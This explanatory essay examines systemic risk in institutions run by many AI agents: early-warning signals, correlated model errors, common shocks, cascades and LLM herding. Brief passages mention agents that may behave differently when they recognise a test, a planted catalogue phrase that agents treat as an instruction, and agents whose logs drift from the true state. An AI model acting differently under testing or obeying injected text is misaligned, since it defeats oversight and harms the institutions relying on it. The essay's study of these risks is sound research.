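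The most discouraging recent result concerns honey bees. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) found a suitable tipping point in three mathematical models of bee colonies. As more foraging bees die, the colony shrinks towards zero and recovers more slowly. The team then simulated the data a beekeeper might collect. With 10,000 days of data, the warning signals became statistically significant after about 1,600 days if sampling was frequent enough. With 365 days, no lasting signal appeared at any sampling frequency. Mites and their associated virus can destroy a colony within one or two years, so it could die before the signals became significant.

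The real data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1.

| Indicator from hive temperature | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
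|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in healthy hives as well as in those about to collapse. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better warning than either. Ten hives are too few for precise figures, and temperature is a loose proxy for the number of bees, because in several hives it held steady while the colony shrank. The noise was also strongly correlated over time. An institution's data could easily have the same problems, so anyone proposing a sophisticated indicator should check whether it works better than tracking the average.

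The evidence from people is a little better. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked for slowing in students' maths practice. Many apparent false alarms preceded other large changes, and almost 78% of the students with early signals had a major shift in their grades. The signals show that the present state is weakening but not what will replace it, so in an institution they might precede either a collapse or a successful reform.

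### Changes in structure that look like slowing

Institutions change their structure far more often than lakes do, and such a change can imitate the slowing that precedes collapse. If an approvals office adds a human sign-off to every decision, a surge of applications will take longer to clear and *a* will rise, even though the office may well be safer than before.

Even a change in record-keeping can raise autocorrelation. Suppose each day's disturbance fades completely by the next day, so the true autocorrelation is zero. If someone replaces the daily figure with a five-day moving average, consecutive figures share four of their five days, and the autocorrelation rises to 0.8.

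Analysts can also compare many units at once instead of following one unit through time, so they don't need a long record. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) explains how this can mislead. In an uneven network, the variance across units comes partly from fixed differences between them and partly from fluctuations, and only the fluctuations reflect slower recovery.

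Say that half of a firm's branches normally have a backlog of 10 cases and the other half 20. This fixed difference contributes 25 to the variance across branches, and fluctuations add 1.33, for a total of 26.33. A reorganisation then brings the usual backlogs to 12 and 18, which cuts the fixed part to 9. If slower recovery also raises the part from fluctuations to 5.26, the total is 14.26. The variance across branches has fallen by nearly half even though the risk of collapse has grown.

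In simulations reported in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026), the ordinary variance steepened as expected before a tipping point in at most a fifth of cases when the links between units weakened. When each unit was measured against its own baseline, the steepening appeared in a large majority of networks under almost all conditions. To apply this method, the firm would subtract each branch's usual backlog, which requires records from a period when the firm was known to be healthy.

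### Watching an institution and testing it

Suppose a claims desk can clear 100 cases a day. If 90 new cases arrive each day, it works off a surge of 50 extra cases in five days. If 98 arrive, the same surge takes 25 days, even though the desk handles each case as fast as before. Longer recovery is useful evidence that spare capacity is running out, but it doesn't prove that there is a tipping point, because fewer arrivals would shorten recovery again. There might be a tipping point if delays created more work, for instance if applicants' agents resubmitted every request that had gone unanswered for a day.

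On an exchange, recovery time is how long the gap between buying and selling prices takes to return to normal after a large order. In a marketplace, it could be how long the on-time delivery rate takes to recover after a lapse in enforcement. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026), a theoretical model of coordinating agents, suggests tracking how much their disagreement fluctuates. In the model, recovery time grows without limit as coordination nears a breakdown.

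Compliance may give no warning of collapse if the agents are too alike. In the trading game used earlier to define the stability margin, compliance stays at 100% until the margin reaches zero, so there are no fluctuations to measure before then. Human traders differ in patience and temptation, so a few would probably start cheating early, while a thousand copies of one agent might all start at the same time.

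All of these measurements can be passive, which takes little effort and disturbs nobody, but the observer then doesn't know how large the disturbances were or whether they have changed. A small, deliberate test removes much of this uncertainty. Someone could submit 50 planted applications to an office at a known time, or take 5% of a marketplace's agents offline for a minute, and measure how quickly it returns to normal. More background noise would make the result less precise, but repeating the test would help.

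Scheffer and colleagues note that the disturbances used to test recovery can be very small, because only the speed of return near the resting point matters. In models of large systems, testing one small area can be enough. They thought such tests impractical for most natural systems, but an institution with good logs and replaceable agents is easier to test than a forest. When Dakos compared indicators in three models of desertification, only recovery time after a disturbance worked reliably in all three.

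Testing with planted applicants delays real ones, and agents that recognise a test may behave differently during it. A small test also can't show what would happen if half the agents failed at once.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) reports a larger test on groups of language-model agents. Twelve agents played a repeated game in groups of four. Each round, every agent received 10 units and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. A contributed unit returned only 0.4 to the agent that gave it, so an agent could gain by holding back while others contributed. The experimenters replaced four of the twelve agents at round 10 or round 20 and tracked the recovery for five rounds. The agents' stated expectations recovered faster than their contributions, so an auditor who only asked them what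 the norm was would have judged the recovery complete too early. Norms recovered better when they had more time to form before the replacement. The agents ran on small models such as GPT-4o-mini, so current systems may recover at different speeds.

Simulations can also measure directly how far a community is from collapse, by letting some communities fail. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 25 GPT-4o agents in a community where they had to work for scarce resources to stay alive. They used repeated runs to estimate whether a population of each size tended to grow or shrink. This gave them a stable population size and a lower threshold below which the community tended to collapse. The gap between the two was 19.0 residents by default but only 5.4 when prompts suppressed the agents' benevolence, so suddenly losing about six residents could start a collapse. The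 environment was deliberately harsh, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the thresholds depend on the model. Operators can't repeatedly run a real marketplace until it collapses, but a test copy with the same rules and agents could give them at least a rough estimate of how close it is to collapse.

In open environments, an observer sees only some of the agents, so it matters which ones they watch. In *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, Kato and Masuda (2026) looked for advance warning of the point at which units in a network synchronise. They simulated networks in which each unit repeats its own cycle and influences its neighbours. In networks of 100 units, watching four well-chosen units worked nearly as well as watching all 100 on two measures of success. However, choosing those four required observing all 100 beforehand, which an outsider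 on the open internet can't do.

### Critical dynamics in long-running agents

A single agent can also fail abruptly after many apparently sound steps. In *World Model Science*, a paper for a May 2027 conference, Song and Cai tested whether such failures resemble slides in a sandpile, where each added grain may cause a slide of almost any size. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, because the pile reaches its critical state without anyone tuning it. Song and Cai compared the task state implied by an agent's log with the true state at each step, and recorded how long the errors lasted and how large they grew.

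Song and Cai deliberately added stress in a controlled puzzle of 64 steps, and the level of stress predicted collapse with an AUC of 0.979. When they used stress that arose naturally early in a simulated retail customer-service task to predict later failure, the AUC dropped to 0.616. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well, and adding the stress measure improved the prediction only slightly. Errors came in clusters, but a simple model in which an agent tends to stay right or stay wrong explained part of the pattern. Song and Cai conclude that their evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

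Another measurement may be more useful to an institution. In a set of general-assistant tasks, agents often kept taking valid actions after their understanding of the task had become wrong, especially when drawing intermediate conclusions. A monitor that checked only whether each action was permitted would miss this error. Regularly comparing an agent's records with the real state of the account or order could catch it before the task ends.

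## Shared models and correlated mistakes

An insurer can find the error and correct a few payments when one AI claims agent misreads a policy, but it may not have enough staff to correct the payments if a thousand agents misread it in the same hour. An institution's ability to absorb its agents' mistakes therefore depends on how often those mistakes coincide. Slow recovery from earlier disturbances is not a warning sign of coinciding mistakes or of other sudden shocks.

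### Common shocks and contagion

A common shock is a single fault or event that hits many agents at once because they share a model, supplier or data source. For example, an update might make every pricing agent on a certain model misplace decimal points, even if the agents never interact. Contagion is the spread of a failure or behaviour from one agent to another through their interaction, as when one agent misplaces a decimal point and its competitors copy the price.

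One way to distinguish a common shock, such as a bad update to a shared model, from contagion is to ask whether the agents would still have failed if they couldn't observe or contact each other. Timing also helps, since a common shock tends to hit all the exposed agents at once, while contagion follows the links between them. The distinction matters because cutting those links stops contagion but doesn't fix a bad update.

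A hidden shared factor and contagion between agents can both contribute to the same failures. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, note that the two can look the same in aggregate data. To tell them apart, an investigator needs logs of when each agent failed, what it ran on and which other agents it had dealt with.

### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Supplier concentration measures how far participants depend on a few suppliers. Economists often calculate it with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a single supplier and 0.1 for ten equal ones. The Cambridge survey's figures for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can't go directly into this index, because firms with several suppliers count more than once.

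Correlation of behaviour measures how similarly agents act on the same inputs, while correlation of errors measures how much they tend to be wrong on the same cases. The two can differ a lot. If two loan agents each decide 90% of applications correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of applications and both are wrong on 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of applications, almost entirely because both are usually right, even though their error correlation is zero.

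The right measure depends on the institution. A journal wants referees who agree about sound papers but don't all miss the same flaw, so it needs to measure how correlated their errors are. On an exchange, agreement can do damage even when everyone is right. If every trading agent correctly judges a share to be overpriced and sells within the same second, the price may fall much too far.

When a question has more than two possible answers, agents can all be wrong without giving the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Identical wrong answers are worse for a committee that votes, because the right answer can still win when the wrong votes are split.

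Measuring errors requires knowing the right answer, and a bank may wait years to find out whether a loan was sound. In the meantime it can measure behaviour, or plant test applications whose correct outcome it knows.

### Why adding agents leaves the shared error

Suppose N agents estimate the value of the same house. Each agent's error has mean zero and variance s², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r, so their covariance is r·s². The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances and N(N−1) covariances, which gives

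[N·s² + N(N−1)·r·s²]/N² = s²·[r + (1−r)/N].

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks to zero, but r does not change. If r is positive, we can think of each error as the sum of a shared part with variance r·s² and an individual part with variance (1−r)·s². The individual parts tend to cancel in the average. The shared part is the same for every agent, so averaging does not reduce it, however many agents there are.

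The effective number of independent agents is the number of fully independent agents whose average would be equally precise. With n independent agents the variance is s²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above gives

n = N/(1+(N−1)·r).

| Error correlation r | Effective number, N = 10 | Effective number, N = 1,000 | Upper limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
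| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between agents' mistakes is only 0.2, averaging the answers of a thousand agents reduces error about as much as averaging those of five independent agents. Going from ten agents to a thousand adds the equivalent of less than one and a half independent agents.

The effective number can be high even when all the agents share a bias. If every agent overvalues houses by 5% on average, and their errors around that bias are uncorrelated, the effective number will be high but the average valuation will still be 5% too high. Anyone who reports the correlation should also report the average error.

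Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often all the agents fail at once. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time. If their errors are independent, all three fail together in one case in eight. If instead the third agent errs exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three fail together in one case in four.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and measured it on 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got those problems right. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all the pairs predicted only 2.3%, though the true figure is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number. An approvals office should likewise directly measure the share of false applications that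 get past every agent.

### Measured error correlations

Most of the recent measurements of correlated mistakes use test questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice would have given about 13% and 33%. This agreement was higher among models from the same company, and among more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

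Stronger models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of one set of questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models, each with two styles of prompt, provided as much as 3.5 independent judges. Treating those ten judges' votes as independent changed whether a difference counted as statistically significant in up to 28% of comparisons.

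*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent votes above about 2.6. Human annotators aren't fully independent either, but Kohli's figure for them was 5.8.

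*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar limit in labelling products for online shops. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation in the forecasts of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions.

| Source | Agents | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, smaller models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
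| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Spiro (effective number calculated here from the correlation) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human range comes from other research. Part of the 0.77 also comes from the measure itself, which subtracts the same outcome from each forecast, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro did not detect the models' biases spreading to human forecasts on the site, though the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

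Some questions are hard for everyone, but this seems to explain only a little of these correlations. Kohli measured how far the panel's accuracy fell short of what independent judges would have achieved, and differences in difficulty accounted for 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer breakdown. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for the smaller models, and the correlation among the leading models barely changed on their main dataset.

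Other results show that the correlation depends heavily on the task and the models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found that the deviations of one group had an average correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. An institution therefore has to measure r on its own cases, and again after each change of model, rather than take a value from someone else's benchmark.

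When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly gave the same wrong answer and could outvote the models that were right.

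### The common-exposure result

Correlated mistakes affect averages and votes, and they also affect the total harm in a very bad week. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, analyse this second effect with a simple model. The harm from each agent has two parts, one from its exposure to a common shock and one individual. The shock has size M and happens with probability q. The individual parts are independent and have the same distribution, with mean h. The agents' average exposure is 1.

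They look at the average harm per agent in the worst fraction w of episodes, which risk managers call the expected shortfall. As the number of agents grows, it approaches

M·q/w + h,

provided that q is no larger than w. Expected harm is only M·q + h. Without the common shock, the expected shortfall would fall all the way to h, because the individual harms would average out.

In the example, M is 1, q is 3%, h is 0.15 and w is 5%. The expected harm is 0.18. The shock accounts for three-fifths of the worst 5% of episodes, so the expected shortfall can't fall below 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, however many agents there are. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an expected shortfall of 0.752.

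Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any real market. The result also follows fairly directly from assuming that the shock reaches agents everywhere at once. So the theorem is sound, but it does not show how often such shocks happen or how much harm they do, both of which a regulator would need to know. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating these quantities an unsolved problem.

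A record with no common shocks is weak evidence that mistakes are uncorrelated. In the simulated example, a common shock has a 3% chance of occurring in each episode, so there is a 22% chance of seeing none in 50 episodes. An analyst with such a record would estimate a correlation near zero, although the true correlation is about 0.56.

### Calm markets with larger crashes

The same kind of risk can go unnoticed in a market. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, simulated the equivalent of 20 years of trading among 500 institutional investors, 1,000 traders who place random orders and a market maker who sets prices. They varied the share of investors using AI and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the noise in the AI investors' information was common to all of them.

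The largest fall from a peak was 13.8% with 10% of investors using AI and the parameter at 0.3, compared with 39.8% with 90% using AI and the parameter at 0.7. Meng and Chen describe ordinary volatility as comparable across the settings, so someone who watched only everyday price movements could have missed the growing danger. However, they also report excess volatility 48% above the baseline in the most extreme setting, which weakens the contrast between steady volatility and larger falls.

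In this theory, shared information produces the larger crashes only if price falls also damage the underlying businesses, for instance by making credit more expensive. That damage gives the AI investors further reason to sell. Without this feedback, shared noise makes prices more volatile but doesn't multiply the losses in a crash.

Meng and Chen then tried several rules. Selective speed limits made extreme outcomes worse than having no rule, because the fast AI traders withdrew and slower traders couldn't fill the gap. Capping the common-noise parameter at 0.5 helped modestly. The most effective single rule, a limit on how heavily investors could rely on AI instead of human judgement, reduced volatility by 26%.

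These results come from one simulated market, and the speed-limit result contradicts the prediction of Meng and Chen's own simpler theory. Their real data, from quarterly filings by American investment managers, show that portfolios became slightly more alike after 2016, but quarterly data can't show what happens within a crash. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, found no studies of their combined market impact at scale, and recommends treating simulations as a source of hypotheses. The speed-limit result is a good reason to test a speed limit before adopting it, but it isn't enough evidence to reject speed limits in general.

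### Ten vendors with one base model

Suppose ten companies each supply a tenth of the claims agents in an insurance market, and all ten build on the same base model. The Herfindahl index of concentration is 0.1 when calculated by vendor and 1 when calculated by base model. An insurer that used two vendors in case one failed would lose both if the base model went down.

The insurer may not know this. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more companies adapt it, and a firm uses it. No one in the chain has complete information. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence for similar reasons. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and the team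 knew of no public link between them. This suggests shared ancestry but doesn't prove it.

Ordinary errors may be less correlated across vendors than outages, because each vendor adds its own training, data and checks. Across the larger of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, from a typical level of about 40%. The ten vendors therefore count as one agent if the base model goes down, but could count as several if the risk is misreading a policy. A register of base models, versions and hosting companies would reveal the shared outage risk, but finding shared misreadings would require giving all ten agents the same test claims.

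### One model with different data and instructions

The opposite case is a single model that runs purchasing agents for a thousand firms, each with its own stock records, budget and instructions. Concentration is as high as it can be, but on a normal day the agents buy different things at different times because their firms need different things. If they all received the same records, they might behave almost identically.

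The record of real purchases shows how much the agents move together now. The test with identical inputs shows how much they could move together if their data became more alike, for example because every firm subscribed to the same price forecast.

Different instructions alone don't reliably make AI judges' errors independent. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt added less independence than a new family. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern on one dataset, but on another, judges built on the same model were slightly less correlated than judges built on different ones. These experiments gave every judge the same cases, so they can't show how much different data would help.

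An outage at the model's provider would still stop all thousand agents, even if their data varied widely. So would a hidden phrase in a supplier's catalogue that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, if all the agents read it. Measurements from normal trading could show almost no correlation between the agents until either happened.

### What diversity protects against

To see how different base models would change Nagaraj and Lee's example, suppose the agents are divided equally among several models, each with an independent 3% chance of a shock.

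| Base models | Chance that at least one fails | Expected harm | Average harm in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Dividing agents evenly among ten models instead of running them all on one doesn't change the expected harm. It replaces rare failures of all the agents with more frequent failures of a tenth of them, which suits an institution that can handle small failures but not a total one. The benefit is smaller in practice because the failures of real models aren't independent.

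*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulated markets with thousands of AI financial advisers and found that steps to make their advice less alike reduced a measure of synchronised selling by about 60%. When other traders withdrew more sharply in a crisis, one of three simulated economies collapsed without these steps, and none did with them. Staggering when agents act may help less. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) hypothesises that if agents interpret the market in the same way, moderate differences in timing only delay a wave of selling.

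Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation shows both the benefit and the limits of firms using different models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job. If all firms used one model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview at any firm. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would get none. When 20 firms each picked a real language model at random, about 20% of applicants got none, though some of them may have been unqualified. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that applicants can gain on average when firms use the same model, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

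Diversity can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number rose to 3.8. But the vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. An institution that mostly decides routine cases may do better with those three.

A more basic objection is that varied agents are harder to predict and coordinate. A regulator who tests one model learns something about every agent that runs on it, and one correction can fix them all. With ten models, the regulator has ten sets of weaknesses to find, and there are 45 pairs of models whose agents might misinterpret each other. Two delivery agents that interpret "confirmed" differently could each wait for the other, even if neither is faulty.

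This objection is strongest for conventions, where it matters most that everyone makes the same choice, such as which side of the road to drive on. It is weaker for judgements about facts, such as whether a claim is genuine. An exchange can require every agent to use the same order format and obey the same trading halt while encouraging them to use different models to value shares. The shared rules then need especially careful testing, because a fault in them would also affect every agent at once.

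Agents that use different models can also behave alike once they respond to each other. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents with no shared model can still produce a shared risk if they all defer to their peers more under stress. In their example, the average harm in the worst 5% of episodes is 0.29, compared with an expected 0.17. They call the rise in deference under stress a conjecture, and suggest testing it by giving agents less time or conflicting information and measuring how much more they defer.

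## Chain reactions between agents

Agents that respond to each other can turn one mistake into thousands, even if they all run on different models. How far a mistake spreads depends on how strongly each agent reacts to the others and on which agents are connected.

### Contagion, herding and feedback

Contagion can be as simple as one agent passing a wrong figure to the next. Herding is a form of contagion in which agents rely less on their own judgement because they have seen what others chose. Feedback occurs when the result of a process becomes one of its inputs. Positive feedback amplifies a change, and negative feedback dampens it.

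Agents can herd without feedback. If a shop shows every purchasing agent the same invented sales figure for a product, they may all buy that product, but their purchases don't change the figure. With real sales figures, each purchase raises the number that the next agent sees, so a product that takes an early lead by chance can extend it. Runs on banks and investment funds involve the same kind of positive feedback, because each withdrawal gives others a reason to withdraw.

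### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. An event could be a price change, a resubmitted application or a warning that one agent passes to another. One outside event triggers n events on average, those trigger n² more, and so on. If n is below 1, the average total, including the outside event, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1−n).

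| Branching ratio n | Average total events per outside event | Share of events triggered by other events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 98% |

When n is near 1, a small change in how agents react has a large effect. Raising n from 0.5 to 0.58 adds less than half an event to the average total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.98 adds 40 events. When n is above 1, a single event can start a chain that continues until something outside the process stops it, such as a trading halt or a lack of money.

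Totals vary widely around these averages. In the standard model, when n is 0.9, about 41% of outside events trigger nothing, but the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average. An operator could therefore see many harmless events before one set off a long chain.

The standard model is the Hawkes process, which researchers first used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It gives the expected rate of events at time t as

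λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t−tᵢ).

Here μ is the rate of outside events, and the sum runs over all past events, at times tᵢ. The function φ describes how much an event raises the rate after a given delay. The area under φ is n. Analysts usually see only the times of the events, not which event triggered which, so they have to infer φ from how the events cluster.

### The 2010 Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tested whether the branching ratio could have served as a warning. They used E-mini futures, contracts on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. They treated each change in the mid-price, the point halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, as an event, which gave about 24 million events from 1998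 to 2010. They estimated the ratio in separate windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes.

The estimates rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007. Filimonov and Sornette attribute this to the growth of algorithmic trading. When they moved each day's events to random times but kept the number of events the same, the high estimates disappeared, so a busier market alone doesn't explain the rise.

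On 27 April 2010, a cut to Greece's credit rating sent prices down about as much as the Flash Crash did, on similarly heavy trading. But n stayed in its normal range, as one would expect if traders were mostly reacting to the news. In the Flash Crash on 6 May, a large sell order set off a burst of algorithmic trading, and n rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the peak. In the model, an outside event then caused 20 events in total, up from 3.6. At 14:30, 15 minutes before the peak, n was already above its 95th percentile, although the rate of trading still looked much as it had on 27 April.

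This result is promising, but it comes from one crash and one comparison day, both chosen afterwards. Readings above the 95th percentile are also common. A new estimate every five minutes gives about 81 readings per trading day, so around four would exceed that level on an average day. Filimonov and Sornette don't report how often such readings occurred without a crash following.

In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) objected to the method of Filimonov and Sornette, who had assumed that each event's influence fades exponentially and had estimated n over windows of at most half an hour. If some of that influence lasts for days, this method misses it and the estimate of n is too low. Hardiman and colleagues used two-month windows and a function φ that fades much more slowly. Their estimates stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011, with no upward trend.

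Hardiman and colleagues could also explain the trend that Filimonov and Sornette had found. They simulated markets in which n was always 1 but traders reacted faster each year, then applied the short-window method. The resulting estimates of n were below 1 but rose steadily, because more of each event's influence fell within half an hour. On this account, high-speed trading made chain reactions faster without making them larger. Hardiman and colleagues reserved judgement on the Flash Crash warning.

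Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that long windows have the opposite bias, because a few unusually long gaps between events or changes in market conditions can push the estimate of n up. When they simulated events that never triggered each other but whose rate changed from time to time, the method still estimated n to be near 1.

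Both criticisms seem right, so the absolute value of n depends heavily on the method. If n really is always close to 1, its distance from 1 can't serve as a warning. A sudden change in n, measured the same way each time, is more informative, though an analyst should first check whether outside conditions changed at the same time.

### Size and connections

A chain reaction needs connections, and larger institutions usually have more of them. In *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972), the theoretical ecologist Robert May worked out when adding participants makes a system unstable. May considered S species, each of which would return to its normal numbers by itself after a disturbance, at a rate of 1. Each species also affects a randomly chosen share C of the others, called the connectance. These effects can be positive or negative, average zero and have a typical strength s. In a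 large system of this kind, small disturbances die out only if

s·√(SC) < 1.

Roughly, each participant receives pushes from SC others. The pushes have random signs and partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of their number. The system is stable as long as this combined push is weaker than the participant's own tendency to return to normal. With s = 0.1 and C = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 participants. A marketplace that met May's assumptions could be stable with 900 agents and become unstable with 1,100, even though no individual agent had changed.

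Real institutions, however, are not random networks. New participants don't necessarily give existing ones more connections. If each agent still deals with 50 others as a marketplace grows, SC stays at 50 and the marketplace gets no closer to the limit. Firms also divide people and agents into departments with few links between them, and May suggested that arranging interactions in blocks might make large systems more stable.

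May's formula sets the limit on participants too high when there is herding. Agents that copy each other push in the same direction, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose that each time an agent acts, each of its contacts has a 0.1 chance of doing the same. With C = 0.1, an agent among 100 has about ten contacts, so each action triggers one more on average (n = 1). The limit is therefore about 100 participants instead of 1,000. May's condition is a good reason to recheck stability as an institution grows, but it is not a reliable way to calculate a safe number of agents.

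### The Music Lab experiment with AI agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) investigated how readily AI agents copy each other by repeating Music Lab, a well-known experiment originally run on people. In the original, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no download counts. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", each showing its own counts, which started at zero. Showing the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. If quality alone had determined success, the same songs should have won in every world.

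Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs, so that none could have been in a model's training data, and gave the agents the titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite genres. It looked at all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent took its turn.

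The team ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models, with 168,480 agents in total. In one world, 1,440 agents chose independently and saw no counts. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, and these agents saw the counts beside the song titles. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, which the team called weak influence. The other eight listed the most recommended songs first, which the team called strong influence. For comparison, the team applied the same measures to the original data on people.

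The counts changed the results for every model. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the songs' shares of recommendations moved from their shares in the independent world. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that reason before answering stayed much closer to their independent choices than the others did, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence.

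Success also became more unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all songs have the same share and close to 1 when one song takes nearly everything. Under strong influence, it rose from 0.40 to 0.84 among the non-reasoning models and from 0.53 to 0.72 among the reasoning models. Among people it rose by 0.31, which is more than among the reasoning models but less than among the non-reasoning models.

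The team measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between pairs of parallel worlds. Without counts, unpredictability was close to zero for every model. With counts, the non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were modestly more unpredictable than people on average, though under strong influence GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people.

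Early chance events had lasting effects. The table compares two predictors of a song's success in a world with visible counts: its share in the independent world, which stands in for its appeal, and its share among the first 30 participants. The figures are correlations, and those for agents are averaged across models.

| Participants | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
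|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

In the most extreme case, which used the small model Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.998, compared with only 0.118 for appeal.

Among people, these errors tended to shrink. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads followed the songs' appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Among the agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Some models may have had little to correct, since GPT-5's choices stayed near its independent ones. But the result matters for institutions that rely on errors averaging out as more participants arrive, because later agents mostly repeated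 the early choices. Hashemi and colleagues caution that correction might still occur over a longer sequence.

The comparison with people is rough. The people listened to music and could choose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics. People also strongly favoured songs near the top of a list, even when the order was random, but most models didn't. This preference probably makes people look more responsive to popularity under strong influence than they were, so the true gap between people and models may be larger. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75 but didn't change the overall pattern.

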